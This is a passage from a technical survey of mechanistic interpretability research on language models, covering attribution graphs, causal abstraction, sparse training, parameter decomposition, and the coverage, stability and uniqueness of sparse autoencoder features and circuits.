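The program keeps the most influential nodes until they account for about 80% of all influence, and then the edges that carry about 98% of the influence that remains. Here it would keep the three named features and a few of the minor ones. It discards the many features that each have a negligible effect on that prompt. Pruning removes about 90% of the nodes and 99.8% of the edges. Ameisen and colleagues chose the thresholds by hand to make the graphs manageable, and they call them arbitrary.

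A pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so the researchers group similar features by hand. On a prompt about a made-up "National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to "Digital" in different contexts. Only the initial D mattered for the acronym, so they treated the three features as one. They tried to automate this step, but no method they tried could produce all the groupings they needed.

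### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which answers "Austin" when given the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model might have memorised a link between the two cities, or it might have worked out the state first. The simplified graph contains these paths:

```
Dallas  → Texas         → say Austin → "Austin"
capital → say a capital → say Austin → "Austin"
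Dallas  → say Austin                 → "Austin"
```

The last path is a shortcut that bypasses Texas, so the graph supports both explanations at once.

The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested the graph by changing activations in the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model output other state capitals. When they suppressed the "capital" features, "say a capital" weakened and "Texas" hardly changed. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model output answers that were not capitals.

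They then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a matching group of "California" features. On the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Swaps also worked with some places that are not American states, but these required stronger activations.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the direct effect of one feature on the next is almost certain to match the graph, because the experiment uses the same fixed weights and frozen attention. Effects two or more steps away are more informative, especially effects on the model's answer. Setting features to zero often changed too little, so the researchers had to push them to negative values, which suggests that the features capture only part of the mechanism. Even so, the model's answer of "Sacramento"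 is hard to explain unless some representation of the state affects it.

Predictions from a graph can also be slightly wrong. When the model adds 36 and 59, some features estimate the size of the sum while others determine its last digit. Suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9 to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, but the result was 91.

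In May 2025, Anthropic released software for making such graphs from openly available models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations then replicated and extended the work on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of networks.

### From one prompt to all prompts

To get from parses to something like a grammar, Ameisen and colleagues looked at the weights between features, which stay the same on every prompt. Each weight measures how strongly one feature's output matches another's input. Many of the largest weights were meaningless, because millions of features share the same channels and two features can have a large weight between them even if they are never active together. For example, many of the strongest connections of a feature that promotes the names of games were to features with no clear relation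 to games.

The researchers therefore adjusted each weight by how the source feature s and the target feature t behave on real text:

adjusted weight = V × (average of aₛ × aₜ) ÷ (average of aₜ)

where aₛ and aₜ are the two activations. If the features are never active together, the adjusted weight is zero. Many more of the game feature's strongest connections then made sense. But some tiny weights became large, so the result depended heavily on which features occur together and less on how the network connects them. The adjustment also handled connections that suppress a feature poorly.

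### Testing a proposed model

An attribution graph is an attempt at what Chomsky called a discovery procedure, because nobody has to propose a model first. Atticus Geiger and colleagues' theory of causal abstraction starts from a model that a person proposes and defines when that model correctly describes the network.

For the Dallas prompt, the proposed model could have three variables:

```
City   = the city in the prompt
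State  = the state that contains City
Answer = the capital of State
```

The researcher matches each variable to a place in the network. City corresponds to the input and Answer to the output. State has to correspond to particular activations, such as those along certain directions in one layer at the word "Dallas". The researcher also needs a rule for reading those activations as values, so that one pattern counts as Texas and another as California.

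An interchange intervention, the kind of swap described earlier for quotation marks, tests the match. The researcher copies the activations matched to State from a run on the Oakland prompt into a run on the Dallas prompt. In the proposed model, the same operation sets State to California while City remains Dallas. The two must then agree:

network's answer on Dallas, with activations copied from Oakland = model's Answer on Dallas, with State copied from Oakland

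The model outputs Sacramento, so the network must too. The experiment by Lindsey and colleagues was looser because they chose how strongly to activate the California features instead of copying recorded values.

The choice of prompts matters too, because copying the chosen activations from the Oakland prompt would produce Sacramento whether they held the state or its capital. A better test would copy them into a prompt for the largest city in the state containing Dallas. The network should then output Los Angeles if they hold the state, but Sacramento if they hold the capital.

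Because of superposition, a variable in the causal model rarely corresponds to a few whole neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* therefore used training to search for directions along which swapping activations between inputs produces the answers the causal model predicts.

### Training networks with few weights

The methods described so far try to untangle a network after training. Gao and colleagues, whose circuit for closing quotation marks has 12 nodes, tried to prevent the tangle from forming during training. After every training step, their program keeps only the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. It keeps all the weights at first, then gradually fewer. In the sparsest networks, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. A neuron with so few connections cannot easily spread one property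 across many other neurons, which discourages superposition.

The researchers wrote 20 small tasks about Python code and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each one. At the same level of performance, circuits in the sparse networks were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary ones. In one task, the network must follow the variable "current" with ".add" if it holds a set and with "+=" if it holds a string. An attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the code assigns its value. When the name appears again, a later head finds that place and copies the type from it. Working out a circuit by hand took about a day.

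Sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability, so Gao and colleagues do not expect them to match the most capable models. They also trained a sparse network alongside an existing ordinary one, with small translators, called bridges, between the two at every layer. They changed a channel in the sparse network that represented the type of quotation mark, and used a bridge to apply the change to the ordinary network. The ordinary network became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

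Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim described single weights in sparse networks, which does not require choosing a task first. They set a weight to zero and recorded where the network's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote 100 short programs, each a guess at what those places have in common. For example, a guess might be that the previous token is a quotation mark and the current one consists of letters. To score each guess, the researchers switched the weight back on only where the guess applied, and then only where it did not. If the guess is right, the first should restore the network's performance and the second should restore almost nothing. The best guess counted only if it also held on new text.

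### Splitting the weights into parts

Parameter decomposition works on the weights of an ordinary network. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix W as a sum of simple matrices:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each term, called a subcomponent, measures how far the incoming activations point along v and adds that amount along u. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so the method can separate mechanisms in superposition. The method splits up the network's own weights, whereas a transcoder trains new features to imitate them.

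A matrix has endless possible decompositions of this kind. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) lists four requirements that narrow the choice:

- The subcomponents add up to the original weights.
- Each input uses as few of them as possible.
- Removing any combination of the unused ones leaves the output unchanged.
- Each subcomponent is as simple as possible.

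The requirement about combinations prevents false explanations that leave out subcomponents because their effects cancel. Suppose one subcomponent adds 5 to a word's score and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so they would pass a weaker test for being unused. Removing only one shifts the score by 5, so Bushnaq and colleagues count both as used.

During training, an auxiliary network estimates how important each subcomponent is for the current input, on a scale from 0 to 1. There are too many combinations of subcomponents to test them all, so the program fully or partly removes the unimportant ones in random combinations and also searches for the combination that changes the output most. The training objective penalises any resulting change in the output, the number of subcomponents in use, how often each is used, and any remaining difference from the original weights.

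Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. About 10,000 subcomponents played some role, and an average of 205 were in use at each position in the text. In the attention layers, a subcomponent typically spanned several heads, which suggests that a single head is no better a unit than a single neuron. The researchers also used what they had learned about the subcomponents to edit the weights by hand and change how the model predicts emotions. The decomposition does not fully meet the requirement about combinations. It withstood a short search for damaging removals fairly well, but a search eight times as long found removals that changed the model's output drastically. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such searches would not necessarily be desirable.

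Later work in 2026 reduced the computation needed for decomposition. The targeted method recovers only the mechanisms that a network uses on a chosen set of texts. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) decomposes the weights into parts and ties each part to the features it takes in or produces. Its training objective evaluates each matrix locally. Cao and colleagues used the method on Qwen-3-8B, which has more than a hundred times as many weights as the model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied, to recover mechanisms behind the circuit that completes the sentence about John and Mary.

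## How much of a network these models cover

Most methods for reducing a network to a sparse model leave part of the network out. Researchers measure how much they have captured in at least five ways:

| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Variance reconstructed | The share of the variation in a network's activations that the features reproduce |
| Loss recovered | The share of the network's predictive ability that survives when the reconstruction replaces the activations |
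| Outputs matched | The share of prompts on which a substitute model and the network have the same most likely next word |
| Prompts explained | The share of prompts for which a researcher ends up with a satisfying account |
| Concepts found | The share of a list of known concepts that have a feature of their own |

A model can score high on one measure and low on another. A concept that appears in one text in a million contributes almost nothing to the variance, so a dictionary can reconstruct activations well and still lack a feature for it. A substitute model can also match the network's outputs while computing them differently.

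A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct a network's activations perfectly without usefully explaining them. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) point out that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct every activation with only one active feature at a time. Such a dictionary would have a separate feature for every state of the network, so it would explain as little as a grammar that lists its training sentences.

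### Two scores for one autoencoder

Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on OpenAI's GPT-4. They used activations from a layer five-sixths of the way through the network, collected over 40 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text. Their method keeps a fixed number of the strongest features at each token and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty for active features.

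They then ran GPT-4 with the reconstruction in place of the original activations and measured the loss, which is higher when the model predicts the next token less well. The usual score compares this loss with the loss when all the activations in the layer are zero:

loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with reconstruction) ÷ (loss with zeros − original loss)

The autoencoder scored 98.2%, but the score compares its reconstruction with zeroing the whole layer, which damages a network so badly that even a poor reconstruction looks good. Suppose the loss is 2 originally, 12 with the layer zeroed and 2.18 with the reconstruction. The reconstruction avoids 9.82 of the 10 points of added loss, or 98.2%, but a rise from 2 to 2.18 can be the difference between a strong language model and a much weaker one.

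Gao and colleagues therefore preferred to express the loss in terms of training compute. When the autoencoder's reconstruction replaced GPT-4's original activations, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute.

They also fitted a formula to autoencoders of different sizes. If n is the number of features in the dictionary and k the number active at each token, the share of the variance left unexplained is about

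exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, but the second doesn't depend on n at all. With 128 active features, the formula gives these values:

| Features in the dictionary | Variance unexplained |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 28% |
| 16 million | 23% |
| 1 billion | 20% |
| No limit | 18% |

The last two rows extrapolate well beyond the autoencoders the researchers trained. Gao and colleagues did not expect the second term. They suggested that the activations may contain other kinds of structure, or noise, that a sparse dictionary cannot easily capture.

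### The unexplained residual

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) trained three autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the company's commercial models. The largest had 34 million features. Fewer than 300 were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the layer's activations.

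About 65% of the 34 million features were "dead", meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. That leaves about 12 million in use. Some of the dead features may have been rare rather than useless, since a feature that responds to one token in 100 million would probably not be active in such a sample.

The researchers also checked which chemical elements, cities, animals and foods had features of their own. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) report in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that a concept's frequency predicted whether a dictionary would include it. The missing concepts are therefore mostly rare, and a concept's absence from the dictionary is weak evidence that the network doesn't represent it.

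A feature in the dictionary may still have a misleading name, because a name chosen from its strongest activations may describe only a minority of all its activations. One feature responds most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. Claude 3 Opus scored about 1,000 examples and judged that the strongest activations all fit the name "Golden Gate Bridge". The feature also activated more weakly on other bridges and tourist attractions. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that most of the feature's activations have nothing to do with the Golden Gate Bridge.

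Engels and colleagues studied the residual, the part of the activations that an autoencoder fails to rebuild. They took about 247,000 activations from Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 models, fitted a linear map on 150,000 of them to predict the residual from the original activation, and tested the map on the rest. It accounted for between 15% and 72% of the variance in the residual, depending on the autoencoder. It would have accounted for none if the residual were pure noise. The size of the residual was even easier to predict, and larger autoencoders did badly on much the same tokens as smaller ones.

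Missing features could explain the predictable part, because a linear map can pick out a direction that the dictionary lacks. This part shrank as dictionaries grew. The unpredictable part stayed about the same size, at least in the middle layers and when the number of active features also stayed about the same. If that trend continues, a bigger dictionary alone will not reduce the unpredictable part, though adding features from earlier layers did. Engels and colleagues also trained new autoencoders on each part, and the one for the unpredictable part reconstructed less of its input and produced features that were harder to interpret. The unpredictable part still damaged the network's predictions in proportion to its size.

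### Error nodes and pruned graphs

Matching the original network's output is harder with transcoders than with a single autoencoder, because transcoders replace components at every layer and each error affects the layers after it. Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs of a small 18-layer network with a cross-layer transcoder of 10 million features. The transcoder's average reconstruction error was only about 11.5%, but the modified network's most likely next token matched the original's on just 50% of test prompts. The researchers tested only prompts that the original network got right with less than 80% confidence, so agreement would probably be higher on ordinary text, which contains many easy predictions. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the reconstruction error was 21.7% even with 30 million features.

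Two scores measure how much an attribution graph depends on its error nodes, which make up for these reconstruction errors. Completeness is the share of the input to important nodes that does not come from error nodes. The replacement score is stricter and counts only influence that reaches the answer from the words of the prompt rather than from an error node.

In one example, a graph from a cross-layer transcoder had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. The graph from separate transcoders for each layer was almost as complete, at 0.78, but its replacement score was only 0.37. Longer paths probably explain most of the gap. Ameisen and colleagues give an average path length of 2.3 steps for cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 for separate ones. If about a fifth of the influence at each step comes from error nodes, the share that avoids them over a whole path is about 0.80 to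 the power of 2.3, or 0.60, for the first graph and 0.78 to the power of 3.7, or 0.40, for the second, which is close to the replacement scores.

Shorter paths can also misrepresent how the network computes. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested these transcoders on a small logical network whose true circuit was known. The transcoders could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step links that produced the same behaviour, and the usual sparsity penalties could encourage this. In real language models, the two kinds of transcoder also sometimes implied very different circuits for the same behaviour, though this evidence is preliminary. A graph with a better replacement score is therefore not always more faithful.

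The method fails on some prompts. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so Anthropic's researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal. Another prompt mentioned "Aunt Sally" and later ended with "Aunt". The graph linked the answer "Sally" to the earlier "Sally", but it could not show that the model had attended to that word because it followed "Aunt". The researchers estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even the successful graphs covered only part of the computation.

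Pruning removes still more. For a prompt that asks for an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues give the size and completeness of the graph at four settings:

| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 27 | 0.58 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 236 | 0.87 |

The step from 27 to 55 nodes adds 12 percentage points of completeness and requires a little over two nodes per point. The last step adds four points and requires about 25 nodes per point.

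The more evenly influence is spread across nodes, the more nodes a graph needs to cover a given share of it. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies attribution graphs to a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise in many steps. It reports 86 graphs, pruned until the remaining nodes held about 80% of the influence. The pruned graphs had a median of 310 nodes for features in the part of the model that processes the image, and 493 for features in the part that processes text. The text graphs were smaller before pruning but kept more nodes because their influence was less concentrated in a few features.

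*ADAG* (2026) avoids reconstruction errors by using the network's own neurons as nodes and leaving the network's computation unchanged. Its graphs still omit every neuron whose contribution falls below a chosen threshold, and it has to group and describe neurons that can each respond to several things.

Weight-sparse training produces much smaller circuits but requires a lot of computation. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues measured circuits for only 20 small tasks, so the sizes of those circuits do not show how large a description of everything the network does would be.

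### Why rare features are costly

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, offer an explanation of why the last part of a network takes so much more effort to describe. They suppose that a network learns separate skills and pieces of knowledge, starting with those that help most often. If k is a skill's rank by frequency, the chance that a randomly chosen prediction needs it is proportional to

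1 ÷ k^(1 + α)

Once a network has learned the n most common skills, the loss that further learning could still remove is proportional to 1/n^α. The researchers estimated α at 0.083 from how loss fell with model size in the Pythia family of language models. With that value, doubling the number of learned skills removes less than 6% of the remaining loss, and halving it takes about 4,200 times as many skills.

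Describing the network one skill at a time would bring the same diminishing returns. The ten-millionth skill may take as long to describe as the tenth, but it affects far fewer predictions.

The evidence for the model is suggestive at best. Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that a small Pythia model predicted well and grouped those that seemed to depend on the same weights. The theory predicted that the groups' sizes would fall with rank at an exponent of 1.08. The measured exponent was about 1.24, and the researchers put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a network learns comes in separate units. They also found that predictions of most tokens improved at several model sizes, which suggests that most predictions need more than one skill. In that case, a description of a prediction is incomplete if it leaves out any of those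 skills.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose a network uses a billion features, and the feature of rank k is 1/k as common as the most common one, a pattern known as Zipf's law. The share of all feature occurrences that belong to the n most common features is

(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) ÷ (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1,000,000,000)

The sum 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n is about ln n + 0.577, so the share for a dictionary of the 34 million most common features is 17.9/21.3, or 84%. If an input needs 20 features and each independently has an 84% chance of being in the dictionary, the chance that all 20 are there is 0.84^20, or about 3%.

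The table also shows the result for 12 million features, about the number in use in Anthropic's largest dictionary, and for the slightly steeper curve that follows from the estimate of α:

| Features an input needs | 34 million features, Zipf's law | 12 million features, Zipf's law | 34 million features, exponent 1.083 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 79% | 93% |
| 5 | 42% | 31% | 71% |
| 20 | 3% | 1% | 25% |
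| 100 | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | 0.1% |

If feature frequencies follow Zipf's law, a dictionary would need about 480 million of the billion features to include every feature needed by half of the inputs that need 20 features each. Training it would also take a great deal of text. If every token needs 20 features, the rarest of the billion would occur only about 38 times in 40 billion tokens, the amount used to train the GPT-4 autoencoder.

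These percentages depend on several assumptions. Nobody knows how many features a large network uses, or whether they form a definite list. The calculation assumes that the dictionary contains exactly the most common features, without duplicates, and counts every missing feature as a failure, although many would hardly affect the output. The exponent of 1.083 describes skills, which need not correspond to an autoencoder's features.

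Independence is the most doubtful assumption, because rare features probably occur together. A text that mentions one obscure mineral is likely to mention others. Engels and colleagues also found that large and small autoencoders fail on the same tokens, which suggests that gaps cluster. Clustering would leave more inputs fully covered, up to a limit of 84% if all the gaps fell in the same inputs. The true share of fully covered inputs could therefore be well above 3%, but it is very unlikely to be as high as the share of occurrences. Similarly, the English Resource Grammar's any-parse coverage fell as sentences got longer, though the parser's time and memory limits were partly responsible.

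### Rules for attention heads

A dictionary lists a network's features but not the conditions that activate them. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) tried to write these conditions as explicit rules for the attention heads of GPT-2 small. This approach also addresses a gap in attribution graphs, which treat attention as fixed.

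They trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of each head and used an existing one for the features that the head receives. The simplest kind of rule has the form

```
[If] ... [then] → feature
```

The rule predicts that the output feature is active at "then" if "If" occurred earlier. A program can find such rules from the weights. For each pair of input features, one at the current word and one at an earlier word, it calculates how strongly the first directs attention to the second and how much the second adds to the output feature. If both numbers are positive, the pair becomes a rule.

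The dictionary has 24,576 input features, so there are about 600 million possible pairs for every output feature. The program narrows these to 10,000 candidates and ranks them. Friedman and colleagues tested the top-ranked rules on 100 features from each head and found that about 100 rules were enough to describe most features well. Features in later layers needed more rules, and the rules fitted them less well.

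At 100 rules per feature, describing every attention head in GPT-2 small could take 29 million rules, since the network has 144 heads and each head's dictionary has 2,048 features. The whole network has only about 124 million weights. Many of the rules might overlap or belong to features that are never active, but the list would also omit the MLPs.

Some features need exceptions as well. The rule `[://] ... [com]` describes a feature that is active at the end of web addresses, but if the address contains "twitter", that word draws attention away from "://" and weakens the feature. Friedman and colleagues call this an absence rule, and found a possible one for more than a quarter of the features in the first layer. To test the effect, they added one to four copies of such a word to the start of texts that activated a feature. The feature grew weaker with each copy. They also found a few features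 that depend on how often a word has occurred, such as one that is more active when "games" has occurred several times.

Researchers usually interpret a feature from the texts that activate it most, so they can easily overlook exceptions, which are not among those texts. The passive metarule in the Alvey software had a similar flaw, since it worked for ordinary verbs but failed on "cost".

The test was also lenient, because it compared texts that strongly activated a feature with random texts that did not activate it at all, and so included few near misses. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that this rewards overly broad rules. Gao and colleagues describe the same problem with a feature that responds to "stop" only in "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "the word 'stop'" scored high because it covered every case in which the feature was active, even though it also covered many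 in which it was inactive.

### Compact proofs

A stricter way to judge an explanation is to use it in a proof. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for proofs that a network's accuracy over all possible inputs is at least a certain value. Running the network on every input would prove this without any understanding of how it works, but would take a very long time. An explanation can justify skipping most of the inputs. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) notes that the method can score any causal explanation of a network's mechanism for accuracy and simplicity, however researchers found it.

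The networks in the experiment were tiny, with one attention head and no MLP. Their task was to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of them and found that they all worked in the same way. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so 21 gets more attention than 20 and the network outputs 21.

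The researchers compared proofs that relied on this explanation to different degrees:

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | 2⁴⁷, or about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Separate attention from copying, and check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵, or about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also treat all sufficiently small numbers as one worst case | 2²¹, or about 2 million | 70.2% |

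Raising the guarantee from 70.2% to 95.3% makes the proof 16 times as long. Raising it further to 99.9% multiplies the proof's length by another four million. The choice of proof doesn't change the networks' accuracy, so the lower guarantees reflect what the shorter proofs leave out. When short proofs replaced the attention pattern with a single simple trend, the guarantee was usually higher for networks that followed the trend more closely. A more faithful explanation therefore usually gave a better guarantee for the same amount of work.

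The biggest obstacle was the small, patternless part of the weights that the explanation does not cover. A proof has to allow for these leftovers combining in the most harmful way possible. When Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices separately and added up the worst cases, the possible error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual one, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing. In the real network the leftovers mostly do not reinforce each other, but the researchers knew of no way to show this without multiplying out the full matrices. They suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why such errors stay small, and suggest that researchers might in future settle for estimates of typical behaviour instead of worst-case guarantees.

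## Whether the models are stable, unique and useful

A sparse model can account for much of a network's behaviour even when many others would do so equally well. In that case, its parts may reflect the researcher's method as much as the network.

### Features that depend on the random seed

A sparse autoencoder's weights start at random values set by a number called the seed. For *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders that differed only in their seeds. Both had 32,768 features and learned from the activations of one MLP in Pythia 160M, a small language model, over the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

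Every feature has one direction that detects it in the activations and another that adds it to the reconstruction. A program paired the features of the two dictionaries so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall. It measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. A feature counted as shared if both of its directions matched it to the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the features were shared. The figure was 30% for larger autoencoders with about 131,000 features, trained on Meta's Llama 3 8B.

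Training more autoencoders with different seeds increased the overlap only slowly. With nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in any one of them still had no counterpart in the other eight. Many of these were easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so a single training run misses features that a person would want to include. The most frequently active features tended to appear in all nine autoencoders and the rarest in only one, although some unshared features were active fairly often.

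The amount of disagreement depends on the method. Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries reduced it. Autoencoders that penalise the strength of features agreed more than those that keep a fixed number of the strongest ones. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used the penalised kind with smaller dictionaries, had found that over 90% of features were shared. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to local optima, which also explain why Carroll and Charniak got a different grammar from each of their 300 random restarts. Seed dependence is therefore not inevitable, but covering rare concepts requires large dictionaries, which make it worse.

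### Larger dictionaries and combined features

Some researchers had expected a sufficiently large dictionary to contain the network's true features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tested this by adding features from larger autoencoders to smaller ones. Most of the tests used GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features. Some added features reduced the reconstruction error because they carried information missing from the smaller dictionary. Others increased the error because the smaller dictionary already represented their information, so the reconstruction included it twice.

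Some of these overlapping features were narrower versions of one feature in the smaller dictionary, and others combined several. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with pictures that each have one of three colours and one of three shapes. A small dictionary might have six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, while a large one might have nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square".

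The sparsity penalty can favour the combinations. Suppose "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of length 1. If a picture activates each at strength 1, the penalty is 2λ. A single "blue square" direction of length 1, halfway between them, rebuilds the same activations at strength √2, so the penalty falls to about 1.41λ. In the earlier example with two neurons, the same penalty favoured the true directions.

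Leask and colleagues then trained another autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary. It split a feature for "Einstein" into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They concluded that larger dictionaries alone are unlikely to yield one correct set of units, and recommended trying several sizes and choosing one that suits the task.

With a real network, nobody has a list of true features to check against. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* used artificial data whose true features were known. Three of the four leading types of autoencoder recovered only 7–9% of the true features, even though they explained about 71% of the variance.

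### Many explanations of one small network

Circuits have a similar problem. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough for the researchers to test every possible circuit. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network.

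Next they searched for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate. A neuron that simply adds the two inputs shows how one neuron can have two readings:

| Inputs | Neuron's activation | Read as OR (1 or more counts as true) | Read as AND (only 2 counts as true) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | false | false |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | true | false |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | true | true |

Each circuit had an average of 536 consistent interpretations, more than 45,000 in total. Méloux and colleagues also started from two algorithms for XOR and searched for neurons that matched the algorithms' variables. They found 159 matches that passed every swap test, including some for each algorithm.

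Larger networks allowed more explanations. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

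These networks are all tiny compared with a language model. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the problem might shrink at scale, though they think someone would have to show why. In their experiments, preferring the simplest circuit still left more than one candidate. They also question whether an explanation has to be unique. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different entities and make the same predictions.

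Having several explanations for the same network matters for some uses but not others. Calling a neuron OR or AND is harmless if both labels describe the same activations. But if two separate circuits can each produce a behaviour, disabling only one may not prevent it.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

Swap tests depend on how a researcher matches the variables of a proposed model to the network's activations. The usual procedure uses a reversible function, called an alignment map, to rewrite a layer's activations in new coordinates. It then replaces the coordinates for one variable with those from another run and converts the result back into activations. A linear alignment map can only rotate or reflect the activations, while a nonlinear one can rearrange them much more freely.

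*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with unrestricted maps, any algorithm that gives the right answers can pass every swap test on a network that solves the task. Passing therefore doesn't show which of these algorithms the network uses. The proof assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, that different inputs produce different activations, that each layer has activations that lead to each possible answer, and that the network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables.

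An absurd model of the Dallas prompt shows how the proof works:

```
City   = the city in the prompt
Length = the number of letters in City
Answer = the capital of City's state if Length fits City,
         otherwise "Paris"
```

In an ordinary run, Length always fits, so the model answers correctly. If we copy Length from the Oakland prompt into the Dallas prompt, it changes from 6 to 7, and the model predicts "Paris". The following steps build a map that makes the network agree:

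1. Every prompt produces different activations, so the activations identify the prompt. They therefore determine City, Length and anything else the model might mention.
2. Choose new coordinates so that each coordinate has a different value for every prompt. This is possible because the prompts form a list, and there are more real numbers than any list can contain. Let one coordinate stand for Length.
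3. Copy this coordinate from the Oakland run into the Dallas run. One coordinate now belongs to Oakland and the rest to Dallas, a combination that no ordinary prompt produces. Nothing so far determines which activations it should turn back into.
4. Convert it into some unused activations that make the network output "Paris".
5. Do the same for every other swap.

The model now passes every test, although the network may never count letters. The map has become a lookup table of the required answers.

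The proof guarantees only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also trained maps on data. Using sentences like the one about John and Mary, they tested an algorithm with a variable for the order of the names. With nonlinear maps, the algorithm passed 100% of the swap tests even on language models with random weights, which cannot do the task.

The test is much more informative when the maps are restricted. With linear maps, the algorithm scored nearly perfectly only on a fully trained model, and during training its score roughly followed the model's ability at the task. Testing on new cases also helps. The nonlinear map scored poorly on sentences containing names that were absent from its training data.

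The restriction to linear maps needs its own justification, since a network might store some variables nonlinearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a causal variable stored nonlinearly in a pretrained large language model, though there are examples in small recurrent networks. This supports linear storage as a working assumption, but researchers have mostly searched with linear methods and could have missed exceptions. Sutter and colleagues also found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, which suggests that even linear maps can do part of the task themselves.

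Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that a swap can also succeed for a misleading reason, by changing the output through a pathway that is dormant in normal runs. They called this an interpretability illusion. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) answered that this definition of an illusion would also reject intuitive and desirable explanations. They attributed the practical examples to the way Makelov's group had trained and evaluated its method. Méloux and colleagues observe that the two groups disagreed partly about what an explanation is for, since one that misdescribes the normal mechanism can still help people predict and control the network.

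### Meanings that change with the text

A name based on the text that most strongly activates a neuron or feature can also depend on which collection of text was searched. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) found this with neuron 221 in BERT's last layer. Among questions from Quora, the neuron responded most to those about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, the top examples began with dates and described historical events, while in novels they described people taking things out of a briefcase, pocket or coat.

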